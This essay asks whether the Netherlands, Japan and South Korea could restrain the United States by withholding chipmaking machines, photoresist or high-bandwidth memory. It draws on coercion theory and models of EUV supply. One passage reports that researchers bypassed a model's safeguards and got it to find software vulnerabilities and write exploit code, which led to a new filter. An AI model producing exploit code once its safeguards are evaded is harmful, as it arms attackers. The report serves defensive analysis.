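# Could the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea restrain an AI leader by withholding chip supplies?

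## The three suppliers and the AI leader they might restrain

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and making those chips requires products that only a handful of companies supply and that buyers cannot soon replace. Three of these chokepoints are in countries that do not lead in AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Japanese chemical companies make most of the light-sensitive coating that those machines print on. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

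The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China across AI as a whole. Each could in principle order a cut-off, which here means stopping or slowing supply to a chosen buyer. Threatening one would give them leverage over the state that dominates AI only if its government would change a decision to avoid the loss. The decision might be small, such as whether allies may keep using American models, or very large, such as how fast American companies build the next ones.

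### From design file to data centre

AI accelerators are the processors that do the heavy arithmetic in AI data centres. Nvidia designs its accelerators in California but owns no factory to make them, so it sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which is ASML's largest customer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the combined calculating power of the chips that train and run AI), and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

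TSMC builds a chip's circuit in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon thirty centimetres across. For most layers, it first coats the spinning wafer with a thin film of photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then shrinks the pattern for that layer and projects it onto the film. The light changes the film's chemistry where it lands, and a developer fluid washes part of the film away. TSMC etches the pattern into the material left bare, then strips off the remaining film. It repeats this process dozens of times for an advanced chip.

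The Dutch machine and the Japanese material are used in the same step, and each is useless without the other. The wavelength of the machine's light largely determines how fine a line it can print. The older method, DUV immersion lithography, sends light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, and both ASML and Japan's Nikon sell machines for it. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors inside a vacuum. A chipmaker uses EUV for the finest layers of a leading chip and the older method for many of the rest.

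The Dutch machine is made partly outside the Netherlands. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that its optics come from Zeiss in Germany and that an ASML division in San Diego develops and builds its light source.

TSMC cuts the finished wafer into individual processors. A processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver numbers to it, so with ordinary memory it would sit idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, delivers them faster. Its makers grind memory chips thin, stack eight, twelve or more of them, and run vertical wires through the stack so that far more data can move at once. The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung make most HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The Korean companies also use photoresist and ASML's machines to print their memory chips, so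 the accelerator depends on Dutch and Japanese goods for its memory as well as its processor.

Advanced packaging connects the processor to the HBM. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and several HBM stacks sit side by side on a base with very fine wiring, which is mounted on a larger substrate. The packaged accelerator goes onto a circuit board, into a server and, most often, into an American data centre. According to its *AI chip components documentation*, the research group Epoch AI tracks processor wafers, packaging and HBM separately because two accelerators can use very different amounts of each and a count of chips does not show which input is limiting production.

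The time to effect, meaning how long after a cut-off the buyer's output of AI chips begins to fall, will differ a good deal between the three suppliers because buyers use their goods differently. A Dutch lithography machine stays in the factory for years but needs servicing. Each wafer uses up some Japanese photoresist. South Korean HBM leaves the factory inside the product, with several stacks in each accelerator.

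The chip supply chain may have little slack to absorb a loss of supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's technological future, describes a chain already working close to its maximum. It estimates that world AI compute is growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, down from 3.4, and projects a factor of 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography, with HBM and packaging as further bottlenecks. The forecast comes from people who want Europe to build far more compute, and its 2031 figure deserves little weight.

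### The United States as leader, China as the second case

The AI leader is the state whose companies and government hold a dominant lead in advanced AI. This is currently the United States, and compute is the clearest measure of its lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

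Europe's share is less certain. Europe 2031 explicitly assumes roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the EU below 5%, but it draws on Epoch AI's data and so is not much of an independent check. The ratio of 72% to 5% is about fourteen to one, but the two figures come from different methods, so it is only reliable as an order of magnitude.

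An older count gives a similar picture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered 500 machines and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The difference between 75% and 72% isn't evidence of a decline, because the older study counted known supercomputers and the newer one traced chip shipments.

Counting AI compute by location also understates American control, because US companies own some of the chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

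The American lead is much narrower in models than in compute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), citing South Korea's science ministry, lists 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, though these counts don't measure the models' quality. The contrast suits the three suppliers in one way, because the American advantage is greatest in compute, which their machines, materials and memory help produce.

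China is the second case, and it differs because Dutch, Japanese and American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment already apply to it. Europe 2031 gives China about 11% of world AI compute by electrical power but only about 5% by performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. China also still relies on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get memory from abroad. However, smugglers get some chips past the restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

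### The June 2026 suspension

The idea that a middle power might gain influence by making itself indispensable is familiar in policy circles. Chatham House, the London think tank, lists four routes open to such states: aligning with a superpower, pooling resources, hedging, and specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. It describes ASML as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. A US government decision in June 2026 made the matter urgent.

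On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two AI models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known American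 use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The directive did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested weaker models, some from other companies, and reported that they could do the same. As the company under the order, Anthropic had every reason to call the problem small. It still trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

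On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms given in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

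European politicians took the shutdown badly. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treated it as a "kill switch", a remote shutdown that Europeans had until then discussed as a risk. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune that American control was "something that we have always known, but never really felt" (*Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026). The order cut off even the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission negotiated for access with the White House instead of the company that made the models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

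Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate blow against allies, and that it may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern or a clumsy response to one. The terms of release support this reading, since they imposed obligations on Anthropic but imposed none on foreign governments. The harm was also modest. A week into the suspension, the AI Frontiers commentary *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged that other available models could do most of the work and correctly predicted that access would return. But the motive hardly matters to a government in The Hague or Tokyo, because access to the best models turned out to depend on a decision that it had no part in and no warning of.

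The same AI Frontiers commentary argued that the United States could not go on restricting models for long while it relied on allies for components, since chip production runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Casteels, by contrast, doubts that Dutch pressure would work, because ASML's markets, much of its technology and the stronger legal powers all lie outside Dutch control. He argues that the United States can therefore pressure ASML far more easily than the Netherlands can pressure the United States. Brookings accepts that the dependence is mutual but advises against using it as leverage, arguing that this would invite the confrontation that middle powers should want to avoid. It prefers to let mutual dependence quietly encourage restraint on every side. A supplier government considering a threat to withhold supplies would need to answer both objections.

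### A threat that its maker can take back

A supply cut-off can be reversed, unlike the destruction of a factory. Wrecking a chip plant removes its output for years from every customer, including friendly ones, and no concession by the victim brings it back. A cut-off leaves the machines, chemical plants and engineers in place, and an official can lift the order, so the threatened state has something to gain by agreeing. In June, for example, the US government imposed a restriction, withdrew it after obtaining commitments, and kept the option of reimposing it.

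The June order is only a loose parallel for a chip cut-off, for two reasons. Anthropic could restore software overnight, but a stalled production line takes time to fill again, and the chips it would have made in the meantime are lost. More important, the June order switched off something people were already using, whereas a Dutch, Japanese or Korean cut-off would leave every installed accelerator running. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, most of it in American hands, and a halt in supply would only slow the growth of that stock.

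Withdrawing a threat also does not restore the trust it damaged. By the time Fable 5 returned, European leaders were calling for their own frontier models, as Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes. A threat from the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean government would give American officials the same reason to start paying for substitutes, even if no shipment had been late.

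## When control of a supply gives power over a buyer

When two countries trade, both gain, but one usually has more to lose if the trade stops. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of national power on that difference in 1945, after studying how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, he rejected the view that trade must be politically harmless if both sides enter it freely. Hirschman thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was.

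On Hirschman's reasoning, the United States has more leverage over the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea than they have over it, because its economy is far larger and a general break in trade would probably hurt them more. The case for supplier leverage rests on a handful of goods for which the United States depends on them. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye recognised that a state that imports a good and has no ready substitute is open to pressure from the seller. But they thought most dependence was mutual, and they expected lopsided relationships to even out over time.

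### How hubs form and who can use them

Farrell and Newman, also political scientists, rejected that expectation in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the article that set out the theory of that name. They start from the structure of economic networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In many large networks a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Hubs form because newcomers tend to connect to well-connected nodes, many services become more useful as more people use them, and the people running the busiest nodes learn fastest. Once a hub exists, a single user gains little by leaving while everyone else stays.

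SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send payment instructions, became a hub without anyone planning it. A group of European and American banks opened it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and nearly every major bank now relies on it.

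A government can use a hub in two ways. It can cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also see what passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect. Both require the government to have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner comply.

Farrell and Newman test this by comparing finance with the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies had jurisdiction and suitable institutions, so they could demand data from SWIFT and shut adversaries out of it. On the internet, American agencies could compel American companies to hand over data, but had no legal means of making them cut other states off. The United States therefore gained the panopticon effect there but not the chokepoint effect, even though much of the world's internet traffic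 ran through its territory.

### Small states that host one firm

Both of those cases concern a superpower. It is less clear whether the theory fits a small state that hosts one important company, and SWIFT gives reason to doubt it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, yet Belgium never gained the power to shut other countries out of world finance. Even the EU, according to Farrell and Newman, controlled SWIFT only when all its members agreed on formal sanctions, with American prodding. The EU's financial rules were fragmented, and it had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China could benefit from weaponized interdependence, although they said others might "play a disruptive role".

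ASML also holds its position for a different reason than SWIFT, which banks join because other banks have joined. TSMC buys EUV machines from ASML because nobody else sells them, and it would need them even if no other chipmaker used them. Farrell and Newman class reliance on one country for a good without substitutes as bilateral dependence, the older kind of power that Keohane and Nye described. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that states can get out of this kind of dependence more easily than they can leave a network that everyone uses. For example, an American programme that produced a rival lithography machine could end the Dutch monopoly without persuading the whole world to switch at once. Drezner adds that technologies needing massive fixed investment are generally harder to displace, so ending the dependence could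 still take a long time.

The idea of a hub helps explain an indirect dependence that a two-country view misses. Nvidia buys no lithography machines, so a Dutch cut-off would affect American AI mainly through TSMC, and trade figures between the Netherlands and the United States would show little of that dependence. The panopticon effect hardly applies. ASML can tell from its orders how fast its customers are expanding, but it does not carry traffic the way SWIFT carries messages.

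The United States shares jurisdiction over ASML because it can apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to foreign goods made with American technology. The rule can block ASML's shipments but cannot compel them, so the Netherlands could halt them without American consent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, observes that a country with a near-monopoly over refining a mineral exercises its power through export licences rather than price. The same would be true of lithography, photoresist and memory, so each supplier government would need a licensing office with legal grounds for refusing a friendly customer.

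### What the buyer stands to lose

A monopoly gives little power if the buyer can do without the product. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for deciding which goods deserve attention from a country's leaders:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. The externality is whatever companies and military branches fail to take into account when each looks after its own interests. Nationalization measures how far the resulting gain or loss involves rivalry between countries instead of spreading to all of them. The three terms are multiplied, so a good that scores near zero on one is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. Machine guns, for example, matter in war but are not strategic, because a state can readily buy or make them.

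Ding and Dafoe describe several ways a good can become strategic. The one relevant to a cut-off is what they call the dependency logic. It applies when a good is essential, has few substitutes, and has a supply that an adversary could plausibly reduce, usually because production is concentrated in one company or country. Their military example is nitrate in the First World War. Germany needed it for explosives, Chile was the world's main supplier, and the British naval blockade stopped the shipments. They list integrated circuits as an example from 1980 onwards. They also stress that how strategic a good is depends partly on a state's goals. A government that stakes its economic and military future on AI makes itself more vulnerable to whoever supplies the chip factories.

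A supplier's power also depends on its share of the market, but is far from proportional to it. Clayton and colleagues argue that controlling 95% of an input gives much more power than controlling 85%, because at 85% the buyer can still buy elsewhere. Russia is one of their examples. After invading Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These were poor replacements for the Western system, but they helped to reduce the effect of the financial sanctions of 2022.

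The three economists give the formal version in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). They measure a hegemon's power over a country as the profit that producers there would lose if the hegemon withdrew its inputs, after those producers had rearranged their purchases as well as they could. That loss is also the most the hegemon can demand, since beyond it the target would do better to refuse. Part of the loss comes from the price of imported inputs. If the hegemon or its coalition supplies a share ω of them and stops, the price of the imported bundle rises by a factor of

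(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the buyer can replace one foreign supplier's version with another's. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. With those two values, the formula gives these results:

| Share withdrawn | Price factor, goods (σ = 6) | Price factor, finance (σ = 1.78) |
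|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 370 |

In the goods column, going from 85% to 95% raises the price more than going from 50% to 85% does. In the finance column, going from 85% to 95% roughly quadruples the price. At 100% the formula gives an infinite price, so the buyer can no longer import the input and must make its own or go without.

These figures show the shape of the curve and are not estimates for chips, because neither value of σ is based on lithography machines or memory. The calculation also describes the medium run, when buyers have had time to adapt, so it leaves out the worst effects of the first months. Clayton and colleagues note that broad categories can hide narrow chokepoints. They also assume that only a hegemon can cut off exports, and they count Japan, South Korea and the euro area, which includes the Netherlands,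 as part of an American coalition. They therefore do not estimate what the three suppliers could do to the United States.

The curve favours ASML, which has the whole EUV market, more than South Korea's memory makers, which compete with the American company Micron. But a small alternative supplier helps less when the buyer needs more. Clayton and colleagues say that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. The United States, however, takes most of the world's new AI compute, so a supplier with a tenth of the market could not come close to replacing what it would lose.

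### A two-part test

An AI leader facing a large loss from a cut-off will give in only if it also believes the cut-off will happen. That belief depends on what the cut-off would do to the supplier, so it helps to assess the effects on buyer and supplier separately.

Suppose a supplier government tells the leader to change a decision or lose its shipments. Let *p* be the chance, in the leader's judgement, that refusing will bring a cut-off. Let *L* be its loss from the cut-off and *D* the cost to it of doing what the supplier demands. The leader yields if

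*p* × *L* > *D*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the leader would lose 100 if the supplier cut it off and 40 if it met the supplier's demand. If the leader puts the chance of a cut-off at 0.3, it expects to lose 30 by refusing, so it refuses. At 0.5, it expects to lose 50, so it yields. The turning point is 0.4, the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a cut-off. If the leader would lose more by yielding than from a cut-off, the threat won't work, even if the leader is certain the supplier will carry it out.

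The supplier's calculation begins once the leader has refused. The supplier must then decide whether to go ahead. Let *V* be the value to it of getting its way and *s* the chance that the cut-off, once begun, makes the leader concede. Let *C* be the supplier's own losses, such as lost sales, and *R* the damage from the leader's retaliation. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if

*s* × *V* > *C* + *R*

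Suppose that carrying out the threat would lose the supplier 25 in sales and 30 from retaliation, and give it a 0.5 chance of winning a prize it values at 60. Its expected gain is 30 and its loss is 55, so it would be foolish to go ahead. A leader that can work this out will not believe the threat. Without retaliation, the loss falls to 25, which is less than the expected gain, so the threat becomes believable.

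*p* links the two calculations. If the leader knew the supplier's figures exactly, it would put *p* close to zero or close to one. It would put *p* at a middle value such as 0.3 or 0.5 only if it were unsure of those figures, perhaps because the supplier's government might care more about the prize, or fear retaliation less, than it appears to.

The leader can therefore defend itself by promising to retaliate, which lowers *p* and may cost almost nothing. Building a replacement for ASML would lower *L*, but it would take years and a great deal of money. In the example, any retaliation that would harm the supplier by more than 5 makes the supplier's threat unbelievable. The leader would still lose 100 if the cut-off came, but it could refuse the supplier's demand because it would not expect a cut-off.

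The United States has many ways to retaliate. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country has more power when it can threaten several relationships together. The United States can combine threats over trade, finance and defence, while a single supplier has one main threat. If the suppliers acted together, they could change both how much the leader would lose and how exposed they would be to retaliation.

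The supplier's own losses, *C*, also include any lasting loss of power if the threat leads customers to pay for substitutes. Because of the curve described above, the first small substitute reduces that power the most. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own use of coercion, since other countries then have less reason to leave its network. The same reasoning should apply to a small state with a monopoly. A Dutch government that valued ASML's position over the next twenty years would include part of that position's value in *C*.

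The leader's calculation holds only if giving in removes the danger. If the leader thinks there is a chance *q* that the cut-off will come even after it has conceded, it yields only when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, yielding reduces its expected loss from a cut-off by 30, which is less than the 40 it gives up by conceding, so it refuses. The supplier therefore has to convince the leader that conceding will prevent the cut-off, as well as that refusing will bring it on. Giving that assurance can be difficult, as the June order on Anthropic's models shows, because the US government kept the right to reimpose the order.

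Drezner's summary of the research on sanctions fits both calculations fairly well. Sanctions work more often when the demand is clear, when other countries support them, when no third country steps in to supply the target, and when the two sides expect little conflict in future. Between allies, that last condition would give the United States less reason to fear that a concession to the Dutch would weaken it in some later fight, but would also make the Dutch more reluctant to threaten a friend.

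### Three conditions for leverage

The essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* (2026) offers a shorter checklist. Its author, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the talks of 2022–2024 in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China, and interviewed former officials from both governments. Dylan chose ASML as the strongest case a middle power could hope for and concluded that the company gave the Dutch little leverage by itself. The essay then proposes three conditions that a middle power must meet:

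- It controls a chokepoint that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
- Losing access costs the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand escalation for as long as it needs to, including escalation into other areas such as finance or security.

Control of a chokepoint makes *L* large in the leader's calculation, and the ability to withstand escalation relates to *R* in the supplier's calculation. Any test of this kind should include both factors.

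Dylan's comparison of the two powers' losses is harder to defend. In the worked example the leader would lose 100 and the supplier 55, so Dylan's condition holds, yet the prize is too small to make the threat believable. The condition can also fail when a threat would work. A supplier that valued the prize at 300 and had a 0.5 chance of winning it would rationally accept a loss of 120. The leader, with only 100 to lose, would still give up 40 to meet the supplier's demand once it took the threat seriously. The outcome depends on whether each government would gain by its own reckoning, not on which would lose more. Dylan's comparison is a better guide to a long stand-off in which both sides keep losing until one gives up.

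The checklist also leaves out the size of the demand, which affects a supplier's leverage as much as anything on it. The United States might give up very little by keeping its models available to allied governments, so a modest chance of losing chip supplies could be enough to make it agree. Slowing down its leading AI companies might harm it more than the cut-off would, and then even a supplier with a perfect monopoly and no fear of retaliation would not have enough leverage.

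### Threats that succeed leave few traces

The usual figures on how often sanctions work would discourage a government considering a threat. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the standard collection of cases, counted 34% of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 as successes. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and accepted only 5%.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explains why these figures may be too low. A target that believes a threat and would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. The sanctions that governments impose therefore come mostly from disputes in which the target had already decided to resist or doubted that the threat was serious. In the simplest model, where both sides know everything and can compromise on the demand, a government either makes no threat or gets its way at once,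 so nobody imposes sanctions. Most collections of cases miss the threats that succeeded without sanctions. Only 5 of the 116 cases in the standard collection ended at the threat stage.

Drezner looked for the missing cases in American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where formal procedures put threats on record. In 69% of the 195 episodes he examined, the United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them.

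| Type of dispute | Episodes | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environment | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The pattern is the same in all three rows, although the difference for trade barriers narrowly misses even a loose standard of statistical significance, and the 0% for labour standards comes from only seven cases. The Dutch government cannot use these percentages to estimate its own chances, because every threat in the collection came from the United States, and a small supplier threatening the United States would be in nearly the opposite position. But the bias should run in the same direction for export cut-offs. Those that became public disputes are the ones where bargaining had already failed, so they will tend to make the tactic look weaker than it is.

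Supplier states have not necessarily been winning in private. Drezner acknowledges that the selection can also run the other way, when a government considers sanctions but says nothing because it expects them to fail. If the Netherlands has never threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, the reason could be that American officials take care not to provoke it, or equally that Dutch officials think the threat would not work.

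Clayton and colleagues try to recover some of the hidden evidence by using language models to read analysts' reports and company earnings calls, in which executives discuss measures that governments have threatened but not yet taken. This works for pressure that companies know about, but a fear that stayed inside a ministry would not appear in an earnings call. To learn about it, researchers have to ask the officials who were there, as Dylan did.

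## What stops if ASML stops shipping or servicing machines

The harm to the United States would depend on whether the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop only shipping new machines or also servicing existing ones. If only shipments stopped, chipmakers could keep producing at today's rate and would lose only their planned growth. If ASML also withdrew its engineers, spare parts and software, the machines already in factories would start to fail and output would drop.

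### How the machine works and who makes its parts

An EUV machine has to make its own light because no lamp gives off enough at 13.5 nanometres. It drops tiny beads of molten tin through a vacuum, and a laser hits each bead twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Dylan says this happens 50,000 times a second and that the plasma reaches 220,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors then direct the light to a plate that holds the pattern, and from there to the wafer.

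The German company Trumpf makes the laser. Cymer, ASML's unit in San Diego, builds the light source, which by Dylan's count has more than 450,000 components. Zeiss makes the mirrors and coats them with many layers, each nanometres thick. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML warns that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

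The machines have American parts because some of the early research was done in the United States. The Department of Energy funded that research until Congress cut the money in 1996. As Dylan recounts, Intel then formed a consortium to continue the work, which merged in 1999 with a European one led by ASML and Zeiss. ASML received a licence to the American technology, and in 2001 it completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company.

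Drawings and patents would not be enough to copy the machine. Some of the knowledge, such as how to replace the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, exists only as engineers' skill. Even ASML took five years to go from introducing its first EUV product line in 2013 to shipping the first machine meant for mass production in 2018. The next version, High NA, prints finer lines by gathering light over a wider angle. It took almost ten years to develop, and ASML expects chipmakers to start using it for mass production in 2027.

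### What each side could build alone

Without American parts, ASML could not complete a new EUV machine once its stock of light sources ran out. It would also lose its factory in Wilton, Connecticut. Its older products are less exposed, because the simplest use mercury lamps and Gigaphoton in Japan makes lasers for DUV machines that compete with Cymer's. But Dylan points out that ASML's equipment also depends on chips that American companies design, so a complete American embargo would probably delay the older machines too.

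An American programme without ASML would start ahead of any other country's. If the US government took control of ASML's American sites, it would have the light-source factory, the Wilton plant and a unit in San Jose that develops electron-beam tools for finding defects. It would still lack Zeiss's mirrors, Trumpf's laser and the Dutch staff who turn the modules into a working machine.

Two of the pieces an American builder would lack are German, and a Dutch order would not bind German companies. Zeiss supplies ASML under an exclusive arrangement, but a German government that sided with Washington could press Zeiss to work with an American builder. If Germany backed the Dutch, the builder would not have that option. The Netherlands therefore needs Germany to at least accept its restrictions if it is to keep its monopoly in a long dispute.

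Most of the smaller parts would be easier to get. About 80% of ASML's materials by cost come from outside suppliers, and some 900 companies supply parts for its products. An American builder could approach many of them, but it would then have to learn to make the parts work together, which is what ASML does.

### Stopping new machines

ASML (2026) expects capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and is looking into a further 30% in 2028, which would raise annual capacity to about 110. To see what a ban would do, suppose that chipmakers worldwide had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025. That number is plausible because ASML recorded sales of 92 in 2024 and 2025 alone, according to its *Financial performance*, and the product line is more than a decade old.

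| End of year | Machines added | Installed if deliveries continue | Installed if deliveries stop after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 365 |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 365 |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 365 |

A ban on all deliveries would leave chipmakers with 19% fewer machines than planned after one year and 35% fewer after two. The two-year shortfall would change only to 38% if they started with 250 machines, or to 32% if they started with 350. Capacity would fall short by a somewhat larger percentage than the number of machines, because the current model can expose 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor.

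The effect on chips would come later still. If a chipmaker needs six months to install and test a machine, and a wafer takes up to six months to become finished chips, as ASML estimates, a missing machine would start to affect the supply of chips about a year after its delivery date. Output would then grow more slowly than planned, but it would not fall.

AI companies might not notice even that for some time, because AI processors use a small part of the world's EUV capacity. Suppose an older machine exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs for three-quarters of the year, and that an advanced wafer passes through EUV 20 times and yields 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100. One machine then supports about 53,000 wafers, or 3.2 million processors, a year. The EUV work for the world's stock of AI compute, equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, would take one machine between five and six years. Even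 if the memory chips tripled that to 16 years, it would be only about 5% of what 300 machines can do in one year.

Chipmakers could therefore keep AI output growing by switching capacity to AI chips from processors and memory for phones and personal computers. If AI compute kept growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, the rate Europe 2031 estimates, making each year's new AI chips would take about 20 machines at first and all 365 in just under four years. Better chip designs would lengthen that period, and phone makers would shorten it if they kept their share of capacity. A ban on new machines would start to slow AI compute growth after about a year if AI chips kept only their present share of EUV capacity, and after about four years if they could take all of it.

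A short ban would have little effect. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A three-month ban would hold back a similar number, less than 5% of the installed machines in the example. ASML could also keep building machines during the ban and deliver them once the government lifted it.

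A buyer that expected a long ban could not easily stock up on machines, because ASML already has a large backlog of orders. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of orders, and an earlier report by Tom's Hardware puts the EUV share at 65%, or about €25 billion. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research puts EUV at 48% of ASML's 2025 system sales of €24.5 billion. That is €11.7 billion for 48 machines, or roughly €245 million each. At that price, the backlog included about 100 EUV machines. At the planned rate of delivery, a machine ordered at the end of 2025 would arrive around the middle of 2027. The wait has probably grown, because ASML now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

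### Stopping engineers, parts and software

ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff to keep thousands of machines of all kinds running day and night. EUV machines need a lot of maintenance. Tin from the light source gradually dirties the nearest mirror, and a small fault in alignment can ruin the chips on a wafer. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025 and about €8.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although part of the rise came from customers paying to make old machines faster.

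Chipmakers could replace some of this support. ASML tells investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies. It has also begun repairing more parts close to its customers, so there are workshops and skilled people outside the Netherlands, and it reuses 90% of returned parts. Some of its EUV support engineers work in Arizona, where it opened a training academy in 2025. The US government could try to keep those engineers working whatever the Dutch government ordered, and light-source parts would still come from San Diego. But replacement mirrors and lasers would have to come from Germany, and new versions of the control software from ASML.

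There is little public evidence on how fast EUV machines would fail without ASML, so any estimate must assume a rate. The table shows the share of installed machines still running if a fixed percentage of them develop a fault each month that only ASML can repair.

| Lost each month | Running after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 3% | 83% | 69% | 48% |
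| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |

A ban on servicing would in practice stop new machines too, because ASML's staff install them. After a year, chipmakers in the earlier example would have 365 machines instead of the planned 450. If 3% of them failed each month, only about 250 would still be running, 44% fewer than planned. Even if only 1% failed each month, the number running would be 28% below the plan.

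Stocks of spare parts would postpone the first failures, and chipmakers could strip some machines to repair others. A reasonable guess is that a halt to servicing would take effect in a few months, compared with one to four years for a ban on new machines. That guess could be far off in either direction. It could take longer because TSMC has run these machines for years and may be able to do much more of the servicing than it does now, or it could happen sooner if one scarce part stopped many machines at once.

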